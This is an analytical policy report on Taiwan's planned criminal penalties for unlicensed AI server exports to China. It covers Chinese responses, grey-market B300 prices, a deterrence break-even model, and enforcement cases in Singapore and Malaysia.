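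The foreign ministry does not seem to have commented on Taiwan's plan. On 17 November its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American rule on remote access "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests. His statement is easy to mistake for a comment on Taiwan's plan because the Phoenix TV reporter who questioned him dated the American rule 16 October, the day Taiwan announced its plan, apparently meaning 16 November. The Taiwan Affairs Office did not promise such measures in its answers about Taiwan's plan.

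The foreign ministry did respond in 2025, when Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list. A spokesperson said the DPP would ruin Taiwan's interests by complying with American demands, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026). Chen and Zhu made much the same argument about the server plan in 2026, although the plan, unlike the 2025 listing, is not in force. The similarity suggests that Chinese officials have a standard answer to Taiwanese chip controls, so the wording is a poor guide to what Beijing will do. IntelliNews, citing Bloomberg, predicted in June that any curb on AI chip sales was "bound to trigger a response" from Xi Jinping. Six months later, China was known to have responded only with statements, but Taiwan had not yet imposed the curb.

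### What China did

The table covers three measures that are close enough to Taiwan's chip controls, in time or subject, to be taken for retaliation.

| Date | Measure | Targets | Stated reason | Link to AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods | Eight Taiwanese organisations in aerospace, defence and shipbuilding | Cooperation with "Taiwan independence" forces | None direct; possibly a response to the Huawei and SMIC listing |
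| 22 June 2026 | The same kind of ban | Ten US companies | National security and non-proliferation | None found |
| 16 October 2026 | Proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies | Exporters of Chinese technology | Security, with easier terms for open-source work | Same day as Taiwan's announcement, probably by coincidence |

In July 2025 China's commerce ministry added eight Taiwanese organisations to its export control list, which names foreign bodies that may not receive Chinese dual-use goods. They were Aerospace Industrial Development Corp. (AIDC), which makes military aircraft; the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, which develops weapons; the shipbuilders CSBC, Jong Shyn and Lungteh; and Geosat, JC Tech and GWS Technologies. The ministry said all eight had "deliberately cooperated" with separatists (Zhang, 2025, *8 Taiwan entities added to export control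 list*). A spokesperson accused them of helping to "seek independence through force" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *China Adds Taiwan Entities to Export Control List*).

The best argument for linking China's export controls on eight Taiwanese firms to chips is the timing, since Taiwan had listed Huawei and SMIC about a month earlier. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan unfazed as China puts 8 Taiwanese firms on export control list* (2025), Chang Wu-ueh, who directs a centre for cross-strait relations at Tamkang University, put Taiwan's listing first among three possible causes. The other two were Taiwan's annual Han Kuang military exercises, which were starting at the time, and a general message against independence. Wu Se-chih, a consultant at the research group Taiwan Thinktank, mentioned recent speeches by President Lai Ching-te and the government's drive to make more of its own weapons, but not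 the chip listing.

The military explanations fit the choice of targets better. If Beijing had wanted to punish Taiwan for restricting chips, it would more likely have chosen companies known for chips or electronics, and none of the eight is. The ministry's stated reason also concerns armed force. Anger over Huawei may have influenced the timing, but there is no good evidence that it did. The sanctions cannot have been a reaction to the AI server controls, because Taiwan had not yet proposed them.

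They also seem to have done little harm. Wu called the measure "more superficial than substantive". AIDC expected "limited impact" on its civilian business and said its defence side bought nothing from Chinese suppliers. CSBC called its Chinese supply chain "extremely small", and Lungteh said it could easily replace its Chinese parts. Companies have reasons to play down such news, but military suppliers in Taiwan do tend to avoid Chinese parts.

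CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, noted that the eight were the first non-American names on the list. It warned that the ban might also cover products made outside China with Chinese materials. Beijing also uses the list for bargaining. It had previously listed 71 American organisations, and it suspended enforcement against 28 of them for 90 days after trade talks in Geneva.

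Server makers could be hurt much more than shipyards. A ban on dual-use goods might cut off some rare-earth magnets for fans and other motors, but a company like Quanta could still buy ordinary Chinese cables and casings. Such a ban would also harm China, where several server makers have factories and many employees. More than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and parts for information and communication products, according to SunMedia, so Beijing would be risking supplies that its own electronics industry needs.

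The June 2026 sanctions are weaker evidence of retaliation, although they came only five days after Chen's reply. China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) named ten American companies, including drone maker Red Cat, vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense and two rare-earth producers, and barred people in any country from passing Chinese dual-use goods to them. None of the ten is known for making AI servers, and Chinese experts quoted in *What wrongdoings have the 10 sanctioned US defense firms committed* (Ding and Ma, 2026) said the sanctions were meant to counter American arms sales to Taiwan.

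China's commerce ministry announced draft controls on 23 technologies on 16 October, within an hour of press reports in Taiwan about the Taiwanese minister's plan. The announcement was probably not a response to the plan. The ministry could hardly have drafted the controls that quickly, and its spokesperson did not mention Taiwan in the explanation Yicai published. The draft also covers Chinese technology going abroad, not the hardware shipments to China that Taiwan's plan covers.

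### The April 2026 rules

China could also act against individual companies that obey foreign export controls. In April 2026 it introduced rules against foreign sanctions that reach beyond its borders. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution called them a legal means of retaliating against countries that stop China from obtaining key products. She said they are part of a growing body of economic security law that covers resources, capital, technology, information and people, SunMedia reported.

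They add to the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. Article 12 of that law forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company harmed as a result can sue for damages in a Chinese court.

Wu warned that conflicting American and Chinese laws could affect people as well as companies. She was particularly concerned that Taiwanese engineers living in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of enforcement or of being prevented from leaving China.

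Since 2022 American law has required Taiwanese companies to refuse many of these orders, so they already had to choose between American and Chinese rules. Taiwan's plan would add a possible prison sentence at home, and a company could no longer defend itself to Taiwanese officials by saying that it had broken only an American rule.

The 2021 law is also legally awkward for Beijing, because it covers restrictions by foreign states and the Chinese government insists that Taiwan is not one. A court that treated Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act as a foreign sanction would come close to contradicting that position. The court could avoid this by treating the company's refusal as compliance with the underlying American rule, which would be easy if the company had mentioned American law in its reply to the customer.

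### A refused order

Suppose Taiwan's plan is in force and covers mainland China. A Taiwanese server maker has a factory in Kunshan, near Shanghai, that makes ordinary computers. A Shanghai cloud company that is not on any government's entity list orders 20 B300 servers for delivery from Taiwan, at $400,000 each, or $8 million in total.

If the maker ships the servers without permission, the manager in Taipei who approved the sale could go to prison. The company could be fined up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500) and suspended from trading. It could also lose its supply of Nvidia chips, because the sale breaks American law too.

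So it refuses, and the customer sues in Shanghai. B300 servers have reportedly sold in China for about twice their American price, so replacements might cost $16 million. The customer could claim the $8 million difference:

(20 × $800,000) − (20 × $400,000) = $8 million

That is more than 80 times the maximum fine in Taiwan. If only money mattered and the customer was likely to win, the maker would do better to ship. The prison sentence, the suspension and the threat to its chip supply make shipping the worse choice, which is an argument for criminal penalties in cases like this one.

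The two legal systems would also put pressure on different people. The manager in Taipei would face prison if she shipped the servers. If she refused, a Chinese court could not easily punish her, but it could act against the factory's bank account and the engineers in Kunshan, who may have had nothing to do with the order. Chinese courts can stop people involved in unresolved civil cases from leaving the country, which is presumably part of what worries Wu.

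The customer's case is weaker if the maker never accepted the order, because a seller is ordinarily free to turn down business. A careful maker would therefore check the destination before signing anything, or make delivery conditional on the necessary permits, though that condition could look like evidence that the maker was enforcing foreign restrictions. It would be safer to say that the servers were sold out, which is quite often true.

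Many customers would also have good reason not to sue, because a public claim involving 20 B300 servers would reveal to American officials who had tried to buy them and might put the customer on the US entity list. The legal risk is real, but no such case against a Taiwanese server maker is publicly known. Beijing may find it more useful to keep companies uncertain than to bring a case that it could lose or that would scare off the Taiwanese investors it says it wants.

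### How China's chip policy affects smuggling

China's policy on foreign AI chips both raises and lowers demand for smuggled servers. It lowers demand by discouraging some buyers from using Nvidia hardware at all. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, which the company denied. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use Chinese AI chips, which would leave those that comply with no use for smuggled servers.

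But Beijing's limits on lawful H200 imports give private companies more reason to consider the grey market if they want Nvidia chips for their existing software and cannot get an import licence. This effect should be strongest for Hopper servers.

China could itself reduce smuggling by stopping the servers at its border. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. Chinese companies were still openly advertising restricted chips a year later, so either the checks missed many chips or officials did not extend them to domestic sellers.

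The growth in China's total computing power is impressive but hard to interpret. Xinhua put its "smart computing power" at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in Chinese official counts, it equals roughly 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. The total a year earlier would have been

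2,592 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 1,054 EFLOPS

so China added about 1,540 EFLOPS, or some 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents, is a little under a third of that increase. The two periods overlap by only three months, and the official total may include smuggled chips as well as lawfully imported ones. It cannot show how much of the growth came from Chinese factories.

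More Chinese chips will reduce smuggling only if they are good enough to replace Nvidia's and if supply grows faster than demand. The high price of B300s suggests that this has not happened for the most advanced chips. Less demanding work, such as running a finished model for customers, is probably easier to move to Chinese chips than training a new model, so smugglers may lose customers for older Nvidia servers first, while the trade in the newest ones remains profitable.

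The October proposal could also change where diverted servers go. It would give Chinese companies almost automatic permission to export the technology they need to build and run their own computing centres abroad. They would still need American licences for advanced chips in those centres. A company that could not get a licence might have servers diverted to its site in Malaysia instead of to Shanghai. Taiwan's planned offence would probably not apply to that shipment.

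## Comparison with other countries and the arithmetic of deterrence

Making unlicensed AI server exports a crime in Taiwan would probably stop some smuggling and push some of it elsewhere. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the profit on one shipment, so only the risk of losing the servers or going to prison could deter smugglers. Chinese buyers were paying so much in late 2026 that a trader could expect to profit despite a high risk of both. Singapore and Malaysia had already acted against the same trade, Singapore by bringing fraud charges and Malaysia by requiring export permits. Malaysian customs officers were still seizing servers more than a year after the permit rule began.

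### What a smuggled server earns

A B300 server costs about $550,000 from the factory, according to *倒卖B300*, in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志 (Caijing). The table compares that price with 2026 asking prices in China. All rows but the last use Caijing's figures, converted at its rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Delivery | Asking price | Multiple of factory price |
|---|---|---|---|
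| April | In stock | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 |
| Early August | 8–12 weeks | $1.35 million | 2.5 |
| 8 September | 4–8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) | 2.8 |
| September | In stock | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 |
| 10 October | In stock | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 |
| Late November | Not stated | $3.0–3.4 million | 5.5–6.2 |

Shenzhen vendors gave the November prices to the *Washington Post*, as Shalev (2026) relays in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise puts the markup at five to six times the US price. The figure that circulated during the Keelung case, about twice the US price, was therefore roughly right for April but far too low by the autumn.

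The April prices are also consistent with the Keelung charges. Prosecutors allege a gain of about $287,000 per server. Adding that to the factory price gives about $837,000, near the bottom of the April range.

The prices quoted for servers in stock are asking prices, not records of sales, and they may apply to only a handful of machines, because many people in this market have nothing to sell. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 B300s were in stock there. One night he found 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another broker. Two months later he had not closed a deal.

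Caijing found that most of the profit goes to transit companies outside mainland China. The broker hoped for a fee of about $5,000 per server, less than 1% of the price.

In September a server due in a month or two cost about 31% less than one already in Shenzhen. Part of that discount compensates buyers for the risk that the server never arrives. If the whole discount reflected that risk, and failed orders brought no refund, nearly one order in three would be failing. Sellers would cause many of these failures, because prices rose so fast that breaking a contract was profitable. In Caijing's example, a seller agrees to supply a server for 7 million yuan, but it is worth 13 million when it arrives. The seller can pay the buyer a 30% penalty, sell to someone else and still make 3.9 million yuan more than the original sale would have brought. The chance of seizure on the way is therefore presumably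 well below one in three.

Enforcement is one reason for the higher prices. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that five-year-old servers with A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after the crackdown and a freeze at customs. Some buyers were using gaming GPUs instead. This is decent evidence that enforcement reduced supply, although growing demand for computing power would also raise prices. But higher prices also mean that sellers earn more from each server that still gets through.

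### The break-even calculation

A standard way to model deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), treats a smuggler as someone weighing a gamble. If p is the chance of being caught and convicted, a shipment pays when

(1 − p) × profit > p × (fine + lost goods + cost of prison)

Rearranging gives the value of p at which the trader breaks even:

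break-even p = profit ÷ (profit + fine + lost goods + cost of prison)

Above that value, the shipment loses money on average. A low break-even p therefore means that the law deters easily.

Take 50 servers, the number that investigators first reported seizing in Keelung. At $550,000 each, they cost $27.5 million. At the profit alleged in that case, they would earn about $14.3 million. The maximum fine is NT$3 million, or about $0.09 million. With the fine alone:

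14.3 ÷ (14.3 + 0.09) = 99.4%

Based on expected profit alone, the trader would go ahead unless conviction were almost certain. The fine is plainly too small. Even if it were 50 times larger, the trader would still expect to profit unless the chance of conviction exceeded about 76%.

If the authorities also seize the servers:

14.3 ÷ (14.3 + 0.09 + 27.5) = 34%

Nobody can put an objective price on prison, so the third step needs an assumption. Suppose the trader would pay $2 million to avoid each year inside, or $10 million for the planned maximum of five years:

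14.3 ÷ (14.3 + 0.09 + 27.5 + 10) = 28%

The table repeats the calculation for higher profits and for a trader who fears prison much more.

| Profit on 50 servers | Fine only | Fine and lost goods | With prison valued at $10 million | With prison valued at $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14.3 million (Keelung) | 99.4% | 34% | 28% | 16% |
| $40 million (August price) | 99.8% | 59% | 52% | 34% |
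| $99 million (October price) | 99.9% | 78% | 73% | 56% |

The last two rows overstate what one exporter earns, because the gap between the factory price and the Shenzhen price also covers transport, tax and every middleman's cut. They still show how much prices matter. Adding a prison term equivalent to a $10 million loss to the Keelung case lowers the break-even point by about six percentage points, while the rise in prices between April and October could have raised it by as much as 44 points.

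The break-even point also depends on what the servers cost. At $400,000 each, the figure some earlier reports used, they would cost $20 million in total, and the break-even point with seizure would rise from 34% to 42%.

It matters more whose money the trader loses in a seizure. Keelung prosecutors say that a Chinese company was paying for Flying Tiger's servers. If a buyer pays in advance and cannot get the money back, seizure costs the trader only the expected profit. The break-even point then returns to 99.4% without prison and falls to 59% with a prison term valued at $10 million. Prison deters the trader much more in that case, because it is the only penalty the trader cannot pass on to the buyer.

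The formula also assumes that a trader who is caught keeps nothing. In Keelung, investigators seized about $457,000 and NT$39.32 million in alleged criminal proceeds (葉 [Yeh], 2026, *海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*). The total is roughly $1.7 million, or 8% of the $21.2 million that a man who is still missing allegedly gained from the servers. Some of the seized money may instead relate to the false invoices at Albatron.

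The calculation is very different for people lower down the chain. A sales manager might receive $100,000 for approving a false order, have no money invested in the servers and be willing to pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. The break-even point would then be about 2%. Large orders need help from people like this, so prison may deter the helpers more than it deters the organiser.

### Certainty and severity

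Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. Most of the research he reviewed concerned policing and ordinary crime. Server traders plan for months and keep accounts, so they may well weigh a prison sentence more carefully than a burglar does, but they would also give more thought to a low chance of being caught.

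Taiwan's plan would make punishment harsher by less than the headlines suggest, because people who forge documents or betray an employer already face up to five years in prison. Yeh reports that in the Keelung case, prosecutors asked for sentences of between 18 months and five years over the servers, and six years for one man's alleged part in draining money from Albatron.

The plan would make a larger difference for a trader who ships openly to China without lying, because the maximum prison sentence would rise from nothing to five years. Such traders may exist, since sixteen of the Keelung servers allegedly went directly to China. But a trader facing prison for direct shipment can send the goods through Jakarta instead.

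Listing AI servers could do more to curb smuggling than the prison term, because it would help customs stop shipments. Yeh reports that customs officers demanded a strategic high-tech export permit for the last 56 Keelung servers before the authorities stopped them. Officials could therefore already demand a permit for a suspicious shipment. Once the ministry lists the servers, they could demand one for any shipment, subject to whatever exemptions remain.

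Treating seizure and conviction as separate risks in the model gives an estimate of how much that is worth. Suppose the chance of seizure is 10%, the chance of conviction is 5%, the profit is the same as in the Keelung example, and a prison term is equivalent to losing $10 million. Doubling the chance of conviction would cost the trader about $0.5 million on average, while doubling the chance of seizure would cost about $4.2 million, roughly eight times as much.

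Seizing more servers would require more staff to open crates, and a new listing would not provide them. Officers would also need to recognise a server declared as office equipment. The permit requirement could stretch the same staff further, since the ministry would have to process lawful exports of AI servers worth billions of dollars a month. Exempting reliable exporters would free officials to look at small traders.

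Taiwan also relies partly on American investigators, and there may now be fewer of them. Shalev writes that the US Commerce Department moved export control agents onto the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The newsletter that reports this sounds partisan, and its public summary doesn't say how many agents moved, so the effect on enforcement is hard to judge.

### Singapore: fraud charges and seized assets

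Singapore brought a large case under fraud law rather than an export offence. Its prosecutors allege that buyers lied to suppliers about servers. The charge, fraud by false representation, carries up to 20 years in prison, and the first charges came in February 2025. Preliminary investigations found that Dell and Super Micro servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

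On 1 July 2026, prosecutors in the case charged four companies. By then the authorities had seized S$56 million (about US$44 million) in assets. Five days later prosecutors brought nine more charges against one defendant, Alan Wei Zhaolun, bringing his total to 11. They accuse him of using more than S$38 million (about US$30 million) of criminal proceeds to buy a house (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

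AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that on 13 November a fifth person, the company director Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges concerning 917 servers. That is about seven times as many servers as in the Keelung order. AsiaOne says the charges are for consenting to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) says they are for consenting to money laundering by two companies he helped to run.

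The fraud charge in the Singapore case concerns what the buyer told the supplier, so prosecutors may not have to prove that any server reached China. That weakens the argument that a government needs an export offence before it can act. But if Dell or Super Micro staff knew the real destination and agreed to the sale, prosecutors would find it harder to show that the company had been deceived. An export offence like the one Taiwan plans would cover a sale even if everyone involved knew where the servers were going.

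Singapore has also seized far more money than Taiwan has. Losing a house is a more certain punishment than a prison term a court might impose in three years. Seizures also make the model's assumption that convicted smugglers keep nothing more realistic. Taiwan could seize assets in the same way without waiting for the SHTC listing, as long as investigators find the money before it leaves the country.

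The case provides little evidence about whether Singapore has deterred anyone. The alleged sales came before most of the charges, and nobody has published figures for diversion through Singapore before and after the first arrests.

### Malaysia: a permit rule and two seizures

Malaysia's experience is closer to what Taiwan plans. In July 2025, under pressure from Washington, according to Fortune, it began requiring permits to export US-origin AI chips or move them through the country. Officials did not have to prove that the chips were going to China, because moving them on without a permit was already a violation.

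Both 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport involved servers that needed a permit under this rule. After the first, in June, a customs official said that someone had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that officers seized 30 servers in the second, on 15 October. Those servers were worth about $400,000 each, a more typical price for a modern eight-GPU machine. According to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026), the authorities linked them to a syndicate that had been moving chips through Malaysia but did not name the chipmaker or the destination.

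The permit rule worked in that it gave officers a reason to hold the goods. But the two shipments were worth only about $25 million together, which is small compared with even a tenth of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025.

Malaysia's main difficulty seems to be a lack of information. On 1 December, 16 months after the country introduced permits for chips leaving its territory, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they lacked proper records of who in the country was buying chips. His government asked Washington for the names of importers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Taiwan would face a smaller version of this problem. It could obtain the manufacturers' records, but its planned controls would not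 track servers sold between Taiwanese companies.

The permit rule also failed to protect Malaysia from American controls. In November 2026, Washington introduced licence requirements for five destinations, including Malaysia. By 13 November, two days before Washington announced the rule, bankers had already stopped about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Malaysia then planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the American requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also announced that it would review past shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

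If Taiwan's government expects a new offence to satisfy Washington, it should take Malaysia's experience seriously. That experience suggests that a rule with few visible results may not be enough.

### Whether smuggling would move elsewhere

Moving a route costs little compared with the profit. Flying Tiger allegedly took control of a Japanese company the same month it set out to resell servers. If Taiwan raised the chance of seizure to 40% while it stayed at 10% in another country, a trader shipping 50 servers would lose an average of $2.4 million from Taiwan but earn an average of $10.1 million from the other country. These estimates use the Keelung figures and ignore the smaller loss from a possible conviction. The trader could spend several million dollars on new companies, leases and freight and still come out well ahead.

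*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, found that after Western countries restricted exports to Russia in 2022, their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, especially exports of the restricted goods. Controls still have some effect even when trade is rerouted, because goods that pass through an extra country cost more and some never arrive.

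The evidence that AI servers have moved in the same way is suggestive at best. The Keelung group planned its exports in July 2025, the month Malaysia introduced its permit rule, and allegedly sent 50 servers through Indonesia, which is consistent with displacement from Malaysia. But the group had acquired its Japanese company five months earlier, and the New York defendants allegedly also used a Japanese buyer in early 2025, so Malaysia's permits did not drive smugglers to Japan. The seizures of June and October 2026 show that others kept using Malaysia.

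Caijing describes a trade that already avoids direct shipment. One of its sources brought two B300s from Japan to mainland China, one in March 2026 and one in April. He later contacted a Taiwanese distributor of Nvidia products and met its representative in Vietnam. She told him she could not export B300s directly to the mainland but that there were other channels. According to Caijing, these are transit companies that get servers through approved buyers. Another source said servers have to be switched on in a third country before they go through Hong Kong.

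If these accounts are right, a Taiwanese ban on exports to China would, to be effective, have to cover people who send servers to Vietnam or Japan knowing that they will go on to China. The planned offence could cover these exporters, but only if prosecutors could prove that they knew the final destination.

The prospect of prison does not deter everyone. The man who brought the servers from Japan had already been jailed for smuggling young leopards from Macau. He told Caijing that he did not want to go back to jail, but that he had found a supplier for two H100 servers.

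The American licence rule of November 2026 should make it harder to move a smuggling route within Southeast Asia, but it gives traders who leave the region a reason to try Taiwan. Taiwan's planned offence might do more to keep out trade that used to go through Malaysia than to reduce the trade that already goes through Taiwan. Its value depends heavily on Japan, because a trader could set up there almost as easily as in Taiwan.

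### What a direct charge would add

Officials' basic argument is that the offence would give them "more legal tools" against diversion, in the words of Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors could charge the export itself, which would make conviction more likely once someone is caught but would not make smugglers more likely to be caught.

Supporters can also argue that the threat of an export suspension would make suppliers check their buyers more carefully. The effect could be limited, because a seller who knows nothing commits no offence, and some managers might therefore ask fewer questions. GIGAIPC's conviction should discourage them from relying on ignorance as a defence.

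Making unlicensed exports a crime could also help Taiwan cooperate with the United States. Governments share evidence more readily when the conduct is a crime in both countries, and American investigators have access to messages and payments that Taiwanese prosecutors may need to prove what an exporter intended. The two governments already cooperate without the new law, as Stan (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*, but the offence would make the shared evidence more useful in a Taiwanese court. This matters most for suspects whom the United States cannot extradite.

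### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that can rent Nvidia chips abroad has less need to smuggle them. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, said in early November 2026 that GPUs could sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In summer 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese AI company Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

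Critics can fairly say that Taiwan's plan leaves this route open, but their objection has been weaker since the November US rule restricted large-scale rental.

Closing the rental route could also increase smuggling. A company that can no longer rent 1,000 GPUs in Johor may try to buy them in Shenzhen, which would push up prices and give traders more reason to take the risk. The price of a server rose from about $2 million to more than $3 million in the two months to late November, which fits that explanation, but prices had been climbing since spring.

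The new rule may also have brought servers onto the market. GPU Mart, a company quoted in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), said the rule had caused a surge in B300 sales, with thousands reportedly on offer. Data centre owners who had lost their Chinese tenants would have good reason to sell. If those servers reach China, they could lower prices there and make new shipments from Taiwan less profitable for a while. More servers may go on sale before the rule's grace period for existing Chinese customers ends in February 2027.
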